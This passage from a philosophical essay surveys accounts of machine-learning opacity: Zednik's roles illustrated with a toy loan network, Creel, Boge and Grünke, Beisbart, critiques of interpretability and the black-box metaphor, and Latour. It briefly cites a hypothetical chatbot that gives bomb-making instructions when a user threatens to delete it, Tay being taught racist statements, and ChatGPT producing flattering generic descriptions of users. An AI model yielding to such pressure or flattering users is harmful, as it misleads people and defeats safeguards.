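Zednik develops the relational view for machine learning. He takes an element of a system to be something like a step between input and output, and counts it as epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Such elements may be physical, like the magnetisation of a piece of hardware, mathematical, like a string of binary digits, or reasons, like the fact that the string represents a goal. He considers all of them equally real but doesn't expect them to be equally useful to everyone.

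His main example is a system that estimates how risky it would be to lend to a bank's customer, using data such as income, date of birth and home address. A toy version shows who needs to know what. Let x be the applicant's income in tens of thousands, and let p be 1 if the applicant lives in certain postcodes and 0 otherwise:

- h1 = max(0, 3 − x)
- h2 = max(0, p)
- s = 0.8·h1 + 1.2·h2 − 0.65
- risk = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

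The last line turns s into a risk between 0 and 1. For an applicant who earns 20,000 and lives in one of those postcodes, h1 and h2 are both 1, s is 1.35 and the risk is 0.794. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.6.

The clerk at the counter types in the data and reads off the result. In Zednik's version, to do this properly she has to know that a date of birth starts with the year rather than the day, which she could not learn from the formulas. Her colleague in the back office, who decides on the loan, has to know that 0.794 means a high risk. The developer needs to know the variables between input and output, because he may have to change them. These are h1, h2 and s in this network, but in a large one they may be patterns spread over many units.

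The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do about it. At an address outside those postcodes, her score would have been 0.537 and she would have got the loan. At her own address, no income would have got her the loan, because h1 falls to 0 at an income of 30,000 and the risk then stays at 0.634. These two facts would make the decision clear to her without reference to any of the weights.

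An examiner who checks for discrimination has to know who lives in the postcodes where p is 1, which the formulas don't show. If most of the residents were born abroad, the network penalises foreign birth without having a variable for it. The developer could know every parameter without knowing this.

Zednik organises these needs with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. A *what*-question is about which outputs the system gives for which inputs. A *why*-question is about the regularity in the world that its behaviour tracks, such as a link between income and repayment. A *how*-question is about how the program gets from input to output, and a *where*-question is about where in the hardware it does so. The clerk mainly has a what-question, the developer a how-question, and the applicant and the examiner why-questions. Zednik concludes that for several of these people, making a system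 transparent means "looking out" at its environment instead of looking inside it.

The example shows that "opaque" is relative to the knower, but much of it would apply equally to a scorecard on paper. A line in a manual would tell the clerk what they need to know, and a frank letter from the bank would do the same for the applicant. These two gaps in knowledge resemble the lack of training and the secrecy that Burrell separated from the opacity of machine learning. A large network is a harder case when its own developers cannot say which facts about the applicant made the difference. The bank could not write the letter even if it wanted to, because the experts lack the explanation that the applicant needs.

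Purposes also differ in how much understanding they require. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that even if researchers' interests stay the same, more transparency is needed when there is more inductive risk, meaning danger from drawing the wrong conclusion. Sullivan is writing about scientific models, but the loan network illustrates the point. A rough idea of which factors matter may be enough if the score is used to decide who receives a brochure, but not if it is used to decide who gets a mortgage.

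If relevance depends on an agent's own aims, opacity might seem too easy to get rid of. Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that many processes would then not be opaque to someone simply because that person doesn't care about them. A bank's network, for example, would become transparent to the bank if the bank lost interest in it. Zednik's roles partly answer this objection, since an examiner's duties determine what she needs to know whether or not she is curious. Beisbart, who writes about computer simulations, bases relevance on the purpose of running one. People run a simulation to obtain an outcome, so the relevant question is whether they can know and understand why that outcome arose.

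### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, varies what there is to know instead of who wants to know it. She considers only skilled people with full access, and argues that even they can know a program in one way and not in another. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
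- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

Each can exist without the others. Climate modellers often add "kludges", patches that make the software work but have no basis in climate science. These patches can change what a model does, so even if its algorithm is tidy on paper, its programmers can't be sure which algorithm they have. In cosmology, researchers on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that the field had not noticed. They knew what the packages were meant to compute, but not everything about how the code did it.

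Problems with a single run can be invisible in both the algorithm and the code. For example, when a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Zednik's clerk could cause the same type of error by typing a date of birth in the wrong order.

The kind of transparency that neural networks usually lack is functional. If a network is small enough, an expert can trace an image through every unit and predict how the network will classify it, yet still not know the rule by which it classifies images. As Creel notes, knowing the training algorithm does not reveal that rule.

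She therefore disagrees with Humphreys. As she reads him, someone who can break a process down into acceptable steps thereby understands the whole. But anyone can break a program down into steps, and following one path through it may reveal very little. The easiest path to follow, for example, might immediately produce an error message.

One of Creel's examples fits her scheme poorly. American courts use risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests, and if the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the scores reflect that bias. Creel assigns this problem to run transparency because neither the algorithm nor the code reveals it. But a complete record of one run, including the number of arrests entered, would not reveal it either. An investigator has to know how the police collected the data, which, like the make-up of the bank's postcodes,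 is a fact about the world outside the computer.

### Opaque to someone, opaque to everyone

If opacity is always relative to a knower, no network is opaque in itself. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke ask whether there could be exceptions. They put Humphreys's two definitions into logical notation and add a third. Leaving aside a clause about the agent's nature, a process is *fundamentally opaque* if, for every agent and at every time, there is a relevant piece of information about it that the agent does not know.

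Under the three definitions, ordinary opacity is a relation between a process, an agent and a time, essential opacity is a relation between a process and an agent, and fundamental opacity is a property of the process alone. Anyone who calls a network opaque in itself, in the strict sense, therefore needs to show that it is fundamentally opaque.

In Boge and Grünke's notation, a process is essentially opaque to X if X always lacks some relevant piece, though not necessarily the same one each time. Someone who reads a million weights, and forgets the early ones before reaching the last, knows each weight at some time but never all of them at once. The definitions are flawed because they replace Humphreys's "cannot know" with "does not know at any time", so a program that everyone had reason to read but nobody ever did would count as fundamentally opaque. The definitions work better with "cannot"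 restored.

Boge and Grünke ask whether neural networks are fundamentally opaque by imagining how the networks would look to Laplace's demon, a being with human powers of calculation extended almost without limit. The simulation software for the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has around a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million once translated into machine instructions. The demon could review all of it, though no physicist could.

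Boge and Grünke give the example of a neural network with five hidden layers of 300 units each. There are more than 10¹² paths through those layers, and training such a network may take tens of thousands of rounds. Given the initial weights and the data, the demon could also follow every path and repeat every training step. The opacity that comes from complexity and the opacity that comes from training are therefore both contingent, meaning they depend on the knower's powers.

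Boge and Grünke suggest a candidate for fundamental opacity that they call model-opacity. Suppose a network that sorts particle collisions picks out a pattern that no existing theory predicts. Even if physicists worked out exactly what the network computes, they would still lack a theory to explain the pattern, and there may be no systematic way to find one. Similarly, in 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for some of the spectral lines of hydrogen, decades before quantum theory explained them.

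But the Balmer case counts against locating this opacity in the network. Balmer's formula was clear, but people did not understand hydrogen. A network could likewise leave us puzzled about nature without being puzzling itself. Boge and Grünke only speculate that model-opacity is fundamental, and they allow that a being that could think of every possible theory might overcome it. They also deny that it is unique to machine learning.

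Boge has since repeated that AI adds no new depth of opacity. He compares networks with measuring instruments, whose manufacturers typically know only partly how their products work in detail. When several instruments have to work together, their interaction adds uncertainty, even if there are few parts.

If opacity is also about understanding, however, access to every step may not be enough to remove it, even for the demon. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every relevant calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable was above 1 at one step and above 0.8 at the step before, without grasping that the earlier value helps to explain the later one. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Boge and Grünke accept that carrying out an algorithm is different from understanding it, but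 they think that access to every step would give the demon an excellent basis for understanding. This is plausible because the demon could also run as many variations as it liked, whereas Susan, as Beisbart describes her, knows only what actually happened.

Knowing why a model produced a result can be much easier than understanding why, as a climate simulation illustrates. One model predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart thinks that scientists can know why it gave this figure without too much difficulty, because they know the initial conditions and the model's equations and have evidence that the program solves the equations correctly. But they find it extremely hard to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. Beisbart therefore measures a method's opacity by how hard people find it both to know and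 to understand why it produces its results.

### Whether "opacity" names one problem

Some writers think that better computational methods can resolve opacity, while others consider it an inherent problem of computing in general or of particular types of AI. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, traces this disagreement partly to an often unstated assumption about whether opacity is mostly a property of the system or a relation that depends on an agent's means of access to the system.

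Writers who agree that opacity is a relation have different knowers in mind. Humphreys allows for agents of any kind, and considers the possibility of a science that AI systems could follow and humans could not. Beisbart considers only humans, and Zednik considers people with particular jobs and interests. Greif points out that essential opacity, as Humphreys defines it, is relational too, because it is essential only to the extent that an agent has no realistic way of getting past certain limits. Opacity can therefore be relative to an agent and still be hard to remove.

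Greif also argues that some opacity comes with all computing. A computer can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, so nothing about an operation indicates what it stands for. He compares the elements of a computer model to letters, which mean nothing until they form words, and contrasts them with brush strokes in a picture, where a single stroke may depict something. But the same is true of a payroll program, which accountants and programmers can understand because someone gave its variables sensible names. Greif's argument explains why the units of a network need an interpretation from outside, but not why a good interpretation is so much harder to find for a network than for a payroll program.

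People who complain about opacity may also be complaining about different things. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) collects scientists' statements about the opacity of machine learning. He treats the difficulties they describe, such as trouble predicting a model's outputs, as symptoms of a disease and asks whether Humphreys's notion is the right diagnosis. He concludes that some forms of machine learning are opaque in Humphreys's sense and that this is part of the cause. Another part is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

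This leaves a choice between using "opacity" as an umbrella term for all these difficulties and reserving it for one problem that does much to explain them. Usage was unsettled in 2025, when Raleigh and Knoks published *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. The broader sense fits ordinary usage better, but it may give the question of where opacity lies many answers. The examiner who does not know who lives in certain postcodes has a different problem from the developer who does not know what rule a network has learned, and solving one would not solve the other.

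### The comparison with poison

Beisbart suggests that opacity is a disposition, or tendency, to resist our attempts to know and understand something. This suggestion helps to test the relational view, and it explains why ignorance alone does not make something opaque. Nobody may know how many bricks are in a certain wall, but the wall is not opaque for that reason, since anyone could count them.

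Being poisonous is also a disposition, and it is relative to an organism. A bar of dark chocolate can kill a small dog but leave its owner unharmed, because dogs break down theobromine, a compound in cocoa, much more slowly than people do. It makes no sense to ask whether chocolate is poisonous "in itself". Yet the relation depends on chemistry, and without the theobromine the bar would be much less dangerous to the dog. Cyanide is dangerous to so many animals that we call it a poison without specifying which animals it harms.

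We often call networks opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart proposes that the word then means opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability. With the knower fixed, we can ask what the network contributes. The same experts can explain the exclusive-or network but not a network with a billion weights, so the difference must come from the networks. If we instead keep the large network and replace the experts with Laplace's demon, the difference comes from the knower. Both comparisons are correct, but the first is usually more useful to engineers, because they can build a smaller network but cannot improve their customers' memories.

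Opacity to all humans is therefore a fact about the technology in the same sense that being poisonous to dogs is a fact about chocolate. Theobromine makes chocolate poisonous to dogs, and Søgaard is searching for the properties that make networks opaque to humans. The relational view does not show that this search is misguided, but it does rule out the inference from "opaque to every expert today" to "opaque, whatever anyone does".

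The analogy is limited because dogs can't do much about their metabolism, while people can extend what they are able to understand. Boge and Grünke describe two realistic ways to do this. People can divide the work and share their results in a form that each of them can understand, or they can use tools that they understand well enough. The ATLAS physicists have written about 70,000 lines of commentary for about 250,000 lines of simulation code, and they test the software constantly. Such work can make a system clearer to people without changing how it operates.

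Tools can also move opacity somewhere else. Boge and Grünke acknowledge the worry, which they attribute to Kaminski and colleagues, that other people and devices introduce new sources of opacity. A physicist may rely on a colleague's module without understanding it. An AI assistant that explains neural networks is an extreme case, because it may itself be a network that nobody understands.

Suppose the refused loan applicant has such an assistant. If it tells her only that her postcode was decisive, she has to trust it. Beisbart allows that people can learn from others why something happened, but understanding also requires the ability to work out what would happen in similar cases. A better answer would tell her that she would score 0.537 at an address outside the listed postcodes, and at least 0.634 at her own however much she earned. If the bank lets her submit trial applications, she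 can check this and decide for herself what to do. The network is then less opaque to her, although its weights have not changed and she may not know how the assistant works.

The assistant's best explanation of a much larger network might have a million clauses. The assistant might be able to use it to predict what the network would do in any given case, but the applicant could not read it to the end. In Humphreys's terms, the network would be transparent to one X and still opaque to another. The assistant would help the applicant only if it could also find an explanation short enough for her to follow and accurate enough for her purpose.

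## The view that opacity comes from how networks are described

Someone who can't make sense of the small network's nine numbers may understand it once told that it computes "exclusive or". Some writers suspect that large networks also seem opaque because people describe them badly.

The view that opacity comes from how networks are described contains three claims that people often conflate. The first is that "interpretable" has no precise meaning, so nobody can say what an opaque network is supposed to lack. The second is that thinking of a network as a black box leads investigators to look in the wrong place. The third and boldest is that describing a system as unknowable helps make it so in practice. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

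### Does "interpretable" mean anything?

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers had many notions of what makes a model interpretable, and sometimes wanted interpretable models for entirely different reasons. Many papers declared a model interpretable without arguing for it. The vocabulary is still unsettled. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, reserves "explainability" for unambiguous accounts of the kind mathematics provides and uses "interpretability" for anything less, while other writers use the two words interchangeably.

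The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a radical conclusion in "Against Interpretability" (2020). Andrea Pederferri summarises her argument in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* and for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Words like "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" are not intuitively clear, and engineers cannot readily turn them into technical requirements.
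2. Tracing the causal path from input to output does not fill the gap. A causal story tells us how the algorithm reached its conclusion, but it is not a rational explanation of that conclusion.
3. People mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy.
4. There may be other ways to get those things.
5. We should therefore pursue the goals themselves, with whatever tools work, and stop treating interpretability as a requirement in its own right.

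The exclusive-or network illustrates the step about causes. We can follow the arithmetic from the input (1,1) to the output 0 without learning that the output is 0 because both inputs are on instead of just one.

Krishnan proposes dealing with bias, error and justification directly, and for the toy loan network this can be done without any of the formulas. An examiner can look for bias by sending the bank pairs of applications that differ only in the address. At an income of 30,000, the risk is 0.343 outside the listed postcodes and 0.634 inside them, so the bank grants the first loan and refuses the second. She can look for error by comparing old scores with what borrowers later repaid. If the scores predicted repayment well, the bank can cite that record to justify using them.

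But she has to think of varying the address. Demichelis recalls an image classifier that confused snowy landscapes with wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. More photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Finding a fault is also easier than repairing it. In the loan network, the developer can set the weight of 1.2 on the postcode to zero, but a large network may have no single weight that causes the fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives the hypothetical example of a tester who finds that a chatbot will provide bomb-making instructions if the user threatens to delete it. The test does not show why the safeguard failed, which components were responsible or how to improve them.

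Some researchers who look inside networks have adopted a standard close to Krishnan's. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues (2025) judge interpretability methods by their results on tasks chosen because success would be progress toward an ultimate goal. They put the goal first, as Krishnan recommends, and treat looking inside as one way to reach it.

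Krishnan is right that "interpretable" is unclear, and this should worry anyone who writes the word into a law or contract without saying what would count. But an unclear word can still refer to a real problem. Doctors disagree about how to define health, and a patient with a broken leg still has something definite wrong with him. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* accepts that there is little agreement on the terms and responds by defining them. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) replies to Krishnan that people can interpret even complex deep networks in various respects. Søgaard defines prediction opacity without using the word "interpretable".

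### What the picture of a box leaves out

Taina Bucher, who studies media platforms, grants that the black box is a useful image for showing how hard it is to know an algorithm. But in "Neither Black Nor Box" (2016), Bucher considers it something of a distraction from questions that may be more pressing. Researchers can learn about a platform's algorithms with familiar methods, even if the company keeps the code secret. The algorithm is also not a sealed unit. Ananny and Crawford similarly describe algorithmic systems as assemblages of people and things.

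Wikipedia is a good test case because secrecy plays almost no part in it. Volunteers run it with the help of thousands of bots and semi-automatic tools, and almost all of the code is public. Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, describes how little this openness helped a newcomer, a professor who wanted to rephrase a few sentences in the Wikipedia article about them. Geiger, an editor since 2004, explained that the professor should register an account under their own name, write the request on the article's discussion page, and add a special tag so that a program called AnomieBot would put the request in a central queue, where a volunteer would eventually find it. The professor immediately lost interest, and advice to read AnomieBot's source code would only have made things worse.

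Geiger's other case happened during a conference in Hong Kong in 2013. At 9:43 in the morning, Geiger created an article about saveMLAK, a wiki that coordinated responses to the 2011 earthquake in Japan. By 9:47 another editor had used a tool to nominate it for "speedy deletion", and at 9:48 an administrator deleted the article while Geiger was submitting the tag that asks for a delay. Geiger knew that recreating the article would be a mistake, that any administrator could reverse this type of deletion, and that the hall was full of administrators. One of them saw Geiger's post on Twitter and restored the article at 9:51. A newcomer would probably have lost the article, even after reading the same code.

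Geiger adds an organisation's culture to Burrell's three sources of opacity (secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch), since people have to learn the culture along with the software. In the post *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*, Geiger asks for whom such systems are open, understandable and contestable. Having to learn both may be a considerable burden. In 2003–2006, 25–35% of newcomers who made good contributions to the English Wikipedia were still editing two months later, but only about 5% were in 2010, after the new tools and procedures had arrived. Those figures do not separate the effect of the software from that of the rules it enforces, and Geiger would say that nobody can fully separate them.

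But AnomieBot finds its requests by simple pattern matching. Any competent programmer could understand it, and Geiger notes that a neural network in its place would have added another layer of complexity. The study shows that publishing code is not enough to make a system understandable to the people who have to deal with it, but not that the extra layer would be easy to understand.

*How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?* (Longo, 2025) makes a more philosophical criticism of the metaphor, drawing on phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. It denies that a social media algorithm exists only behind the scenes. People encounter it in the feelings it provokes, the picture of themselves it seems to reflect, the moments when their feed goes wrong, their disputes about it, and their own theories of how it works. On this account, the algorithm is a process that unfolds between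 users and a platform.

In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) argue that the black box metaphor assumes that whatever matters politically is hidden inside the algorithm, and that the algorithm is a self-contained thing acting on people from outside. They say that people who want to open the box make what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. Someone who reads all the code and then looks for its political meaning makes a similar error. Conversely, drivers for ride-hailing companies have worked out how to exploit surge pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm.

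Their main case is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. One user found the result flattering but strangely generic. When others posted their own descriptions online, someone remarked that theirs was the same and that perhaps they were all the same person. By comparing outputs, these users learned something true and useful about the system, but not why it behaves that way, which a developer would need to know to change it.

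Longo and Kudina acknowledge that machine learning finds patterns in more dimensions than human intuition can handle, and that its opacity is a condition of its success. Their charge of a category mistake is fair against anyone who expects a network's weights to show whether a policy is just. But it does not apply to a developer who asks which rule the network has learned, because the answer depends on the weights.

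The claim about misdirected inquiry has the best evidence of the three, provided that it concerns how institutions use a system and how people live with it. Sudmann (2018), in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist statements in 2016. To understand what went wrong, one has to look at what those users sent it. Investigators who think of a system only as a black box can easily overlook the people who supply and label the data.

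### Can a description keep a system unknown?

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did his fieldwork among builders of music recommendation systems, argues in "Algorithms as Culture" (2017) that people *enact* algorithms. On this view, the way people deal with an algorithm partly determines what it is, so it is not one stable object. Carrigan quotes Seaver on audits in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*. An auditor without access to a company's code may try many inputs, record the outputs and look for a pattern, much like the engineer with Ashby's sealed box. Seaver argues that auditors who treat the inside as unknowable help to enact the algorithm as a black box, "knowable only through the relation between inputs and outputs". He adds that they are not responsible for the secrecy, since they are responding to companies that hide their systems,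 but that their work is among the practices through which algorithms come to be seen as secret and remain so.

This could happen without anyone intending it. If regulators, courts and researchers all design their methods around inputs and outputs, few people will learn to do anything else or press for access. They may also miss what is already within reach. Seaver learned a good deal from off-the-record conversations with engineers, mailing lists, patent applications and hackathons. (Latour's "blackboxing" is a different process, because it does not require anyone to call a device unknowable.)

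Auditors have a reasonable defense of black-box audits. In *black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor who blogs as mathbabe rejects the academic argument that such audits cannot give a general understanding of a system. Geiger criticizes the black-box metaphor but calls these audits crucial because they can uncover serious biases. When a company denies an auditor access to a system's internals, the auditor can only test it from outside, and refusing to do so would not make the system any less secret.

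Seaver was writing about companies that conceal their systems, but a similar worry now applies to neural networks whose weights researchers have. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, relying solely on black-box methods discourages people from working out how a network's abilities and failures arise. Calling networks black boxes can also have the opposite effect. Longo and Kudina point out that complaints about black boxes helped produce the field of explainable AI, which aims to open them. Seaver's argument doesn't show whether the description discourages more work than it inspires, which is an empirical question.

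Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, distinguishes the black box around a complex software system from the opacity of a trained model. The programmers of an ordinary system may lose track of its details, but they wrote it in terms that meant something to them, so they know much more about it than the public does. A trained model's weights are obscure even to its makers, who would have no distinct advantage in reading them over an outsider with the same access. Insiders do know how the company collected its data, which model it chose, how they configured it and which features they specified.

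Lo infers that opaque models could make companies easier to inspect. Training usually runs separately from the rest of the software, and most of its code comes from standard libraries, so a small team of outside auditors could review it along with the data. Lo also expects companies to have trouble claiming trade secrecy, because a model's data, rather than its code, now make it complex and unique. This last step looks weak, because if the data make a model unique, a company has good reason to claim them as its secret.

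Lo's advice also shows how a description can discourage inquiry. Lo describes the reasoning of powerful models as beyond human comprehension, and concludes that looking for causes of their decisions that people could interpret is not worthwhile. If everyone took this advice, the models would stay opaque even if people could have understood them.

A weaker version of the claim about self-fulfilling descriptions therefore holds. Calling networks unknowable can prolong secrecy and divert effort from studying them, but it cannot explain why developers who have every weight, and good reason to study their own networks, still do not understand them.

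### Who gains from the phrase

Lo cites a warning from the media theorist Dan McQuillan, who fears that authorities will use predictions to act with the force of law but without its safeguards. In Chicago, an algorithm produced a "heat list" of 420 people whom it rated as likely to be involved in a shooting, and a police commander visited them to warn them. McQuillan reports that police are sometimes prepared to act on an algorithm's output while saying that they do not understand how the algorithm produced it. Opacity then becomes an excuse for not defending the decision, because supposedly nobody made it.

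Opacity works best as an excuse when the public cannot tell one kind from another. Lo points out that a company can pass off deliberate concealment as the unavoidable obscurity of computers. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* uses the term "liability shielding" for a mechanism that protects decision-makers who use risk scores like those of COMPAS, which is opaque mainly because its workings are kept secret.

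Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that the network decided and that nobody can say why. This is false for the toy network. It might be true for a large one, but the bank would still have chosen the data, the network and the threshold of 0.6, and it can answer for those choices without interpreting the weights.

Critics of technology companies also benefit from calling networks black boxes. Longo and Kudina observe that people use the term both to diagnose ignorance (we do not know how this works) and to voice a political grievance (so the public cannot hold anyone to account). The combination is persuasive and leads to a simple demand to open the box. But a company may be able to meet that demand easily. Sudmann examined OpenAI in 2018, when it called itself a non-profit research company and said that it wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly as possible. Its website offered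 little to support this beyond conference papers, open-source tools and blog posts, which Facebook and Microsoft also produced. Sudmann suspects that companies share their software mainly to show what they can do and to attract rare talent.

He also notes that developers have a strong economic interest in calming fears about opaque AI. A company can benefit from calling its model inscrutable when someone wants it to answer for a result, and from calling it explainable when it is looking for customers. Demichelis quotes the philosopher Fabio Paglieri, who finds it surprising that researchers on explainable AI ask so much about how the magic happens and so little about who stands to gain. Who benefits from calling a network opaque is a good question, but the answer does not tell us whether the experts understand the network.

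### Renaming a network and redescribing it

The main objection to the view that opacity comes from description is that speaking of assemblages or processes instead of a "black box" does not make any of the weights legible. Demichelis imagines finding the number 0.42 at neuron 456 and having no idea what it means.

Sudmann thinks that mystifying deep learning does harm and stresses that its mathematics is fairly straightforward. He quotes the AI researcher Roland Memisevic, who finds networks far more accessible than the human brain but acknowledges that it is hard to understand how so many neurons interact. Sudmann begins his essay with a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1976 that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can open them up. This is true of the program that trains a network but less true of the trained network, because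 nobody designed its weights.

The best reply is that a better description does more than rename the network. Anyone who knows what "exclusive or" means can predict all four outputs of the small network. "And" is just as short, but it would be wrong in three of the four cases. It may also be a mistake to look for meaning in one neuron's value of 0.42, since even h2 in the small network means little on its own. A better description can therefore remove opacity without changing any of the weights.

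Demichelis doubts that such descriptions are available for deep networks, because we cannot put into language the rules by which we name things. Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes is supposed to have responded by bringing him a plucked rooster. "Cat" and "wolf" are also hard to define, so Demichelis expects only partial interpretations of networks that learn to recognise such things. But this difficulty affects human classifiers as much as artificial ones. It is a reason not to expect a perfect definition of what a network counts as a wolf, but we might still find out that the network was responding to snow.

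Some networks may also have no good description to find. Imagine a table that lists all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 on-off inputs and gives each an answer of 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss. A network with one hidden unit per row can reproduce the table exactly. If we write descriptions as strings of zeros and ones, there are so few shorter strings that, in any given language, fewer than one such table in 500 has an exact description at least ten digits shorter than its list of answers. Much shorter descriptions would usually predict the answers little better than guessing. We could call the function "Z", but we would then need the table to explain what "Z" meant.

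Networks that do well on new examples are different, because they must have picked up some regularity in their data. Researchers have to discover how much of these networks' behaviour a short description can capture, even if several rival descriptions fit. The answer depends on the network as well as on our vocabulary, and better words help when they express something researchers have found out about the network. None of the three claims therefore shows that opacity is only a matter of words.

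## Latour on how working technology becomes opaque

Bruno Latour built an account of technology around the observation that people can lose sight of how a device works simply because it works reliably. The device becomes opaque to them even if nobody hides its workings or calls it unknowable. A breakdown can reverse this process.

### Two black boxes in a Paris office

Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, starts with an October morning in 1985 at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. A visiting computer scientist, John Whittaker, switches on his Eclipse MV/8000 computer, and a picture of the DNA double helix appears on the screen. Whittaker worries about how long he can stay and whether his programs can compare millions of base pairs in a way that means something to biologists, but he does not worry about the shape of DNA or the computer.

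In Cambridge in 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick did not know whether DNA was a helix, or whether it had two strands or three. In Massachusetts in 1980, Tom West's team at the company Data General was struggling to make a prototype of the Eclipse computer run for more than a few seconds. By 1985 the helix and the computer had become what Latour calls black boxes. He takes the term from cybernetics and adds an account of how black boxes come to be closed. Once a black box is closed, people no longer ask about the disputes that produced it or notice how many others keep it working.

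Nothing about these black boxes is secret. Whittaker can look up the results in a biology textbook or the user's manual, but he won't find the disputes over them there. Latour compares science to the two-faced god Janus, with one face for ready-made science and the other for science in the making.

While a design is still open, technical questions are mixed up with many other kinds. West once got into a building at night to examine a VAX, the computer that his main competitor, DEC, was selling in large numbers. He pulled out the circuit boards, decided that the machine was too complicated and expensive, and thought he could see DEC's cautious bureaucracy in its design. Latour treats this as part of West's technical evaluation, because it helped convince West that his own machine could succeed. But according to Tracy Kidder's book about the project, Latour's source for the story, West said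 it did not matter whether his theory about DEC was true, because it was useful. The episode is therefore better evidence of how engineers make decisions than of what can be learned about a company from its circuit boards.

A black box can also contain a mistake. Watson once thought each base in DNA paired with its own kind, such as adenine with adenine. He had copied the shapes of the bases from textbooks. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared the office, told him the textbooks had two of the shapes wrong, because organic chemists had long favoured certain forms on flimsy grounds. In the model Watson and Crick later published, adenine pairs with thymine and guanine with cytosine. Most readers of those textbooks had no reason to question the shapes and no one nearby who could correct them.

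### Interference: the gun and the gunman

*Science in Action* is mostly about how people close black boxes. In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) turned to how devices change the goals and actions of those who make and use them, an argument he reworked in *Pandora's Hope* (Latour, 1999). He calls this technical mediation and distinguishes four meanings of the term: interference, composition, reversible blackboxing and delegation.

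Latour introduces the idea of interference through two American slogans, "Guns kill people" and the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people. According to the first, having a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. According to the second, the gun is a neutral tool that only makes a killing quicker.

Latour describes the situation as a meeting of two agents. An angry person wants revenge but cannot get it, perhaps because he is too weak, so he takes a detour and picks up a gun. The person and the gun now form a third agent. The Rifle Association is right if this agent pursues the person's original goal, and its opponents are right if the gun's function takes over. Latour thinks it is more common for a new goal to appear that belonged to neither the person nor the gun, as when someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. He calls this shift in goals "translation".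 The gun changes too, from something lying in a drawer to a weapon aimed at somebody.

Latour's example is imagined, and he gives no figures on shootings. The example needs only the modest assumption that people form some of their goals when they already have the means to achieve them. His conclusion that person and gun must share responsibility is harder to accept, because a gun can help to cause a death but has no reasons to give and can't make amends. His own redescriptions suggest a better reading, since he also describes the gun as something that the gun lobby puts into children's hands, which leads back to people who can answer for what they did.

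### Composition: who flies the plane?

Many actions need several detours. A chimpanzee that wants a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt and stops to sharpen it. Latour says the chimp and the stick together reach the banana, and he extends the point to large systems. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," he writes, because a flight requires runways, fuel and crews as well as an aircraft. He attributes action to the whole association of people and things, even if a headline credits only one of them.

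Latour uses the word "actant" for anything that contributes to an action, human or not. He is willing to say that actants have goals, though he notes that engineers would speak of functions. His point about composition usefully corrects stories about lone inventors and pilots, but it leaves out how much each actant contributes. An airline needs both wings and ticket counters, for example, but it can operate for a day without the counters.

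### Reversible blackboxing: the projector

Latour uses the example of an overhead projector to explain why we notice so few of the many things that take part in every action. Lecturers used these devices to project enlarged images of transparent sheets onto a screen.

While the projector runs, the audience looks at the picture and takes the machine for granted. When it breaks down, everyone notices it. Repairers gather to adjust the lens and tighten the bulb, and the projector turns out to have many parts, each with its own function. The lecture now depends on the repairers' practised movements as much as on the lens. In Latour's count, the projector has gone from zero parts to one to many, and a group of people is now involved as well as an object.

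His diagram of blackboxing has seven steps. He gives little more than a label for most of them, but the projector shows what they could mean:

| Step | Latour's label | The projector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disinterest | The lecturer, the lamp and the lens have nothing to do with one another. |
| 2 | Interest | People at the back cannot see the lecturer's drawings, so she looks for help and finds the lamp and the lens. |
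| 3 | Composition of a new goal | She no longer wants to draw on a board, but to project sheets that she has prepared. |
| 4 | Obligatory passage point | Anyone who wants to show a picture in this hall now has to use the projector. |
| 5 | Alignment | Lamp, lens, sheet, socket and technician all work together. |
| 6 | Blackboxing | A case closes around the parts, and users need only a switch. |
| 7 | Punctualization | The projector counts as a single thing, and soon as nothing at all. |

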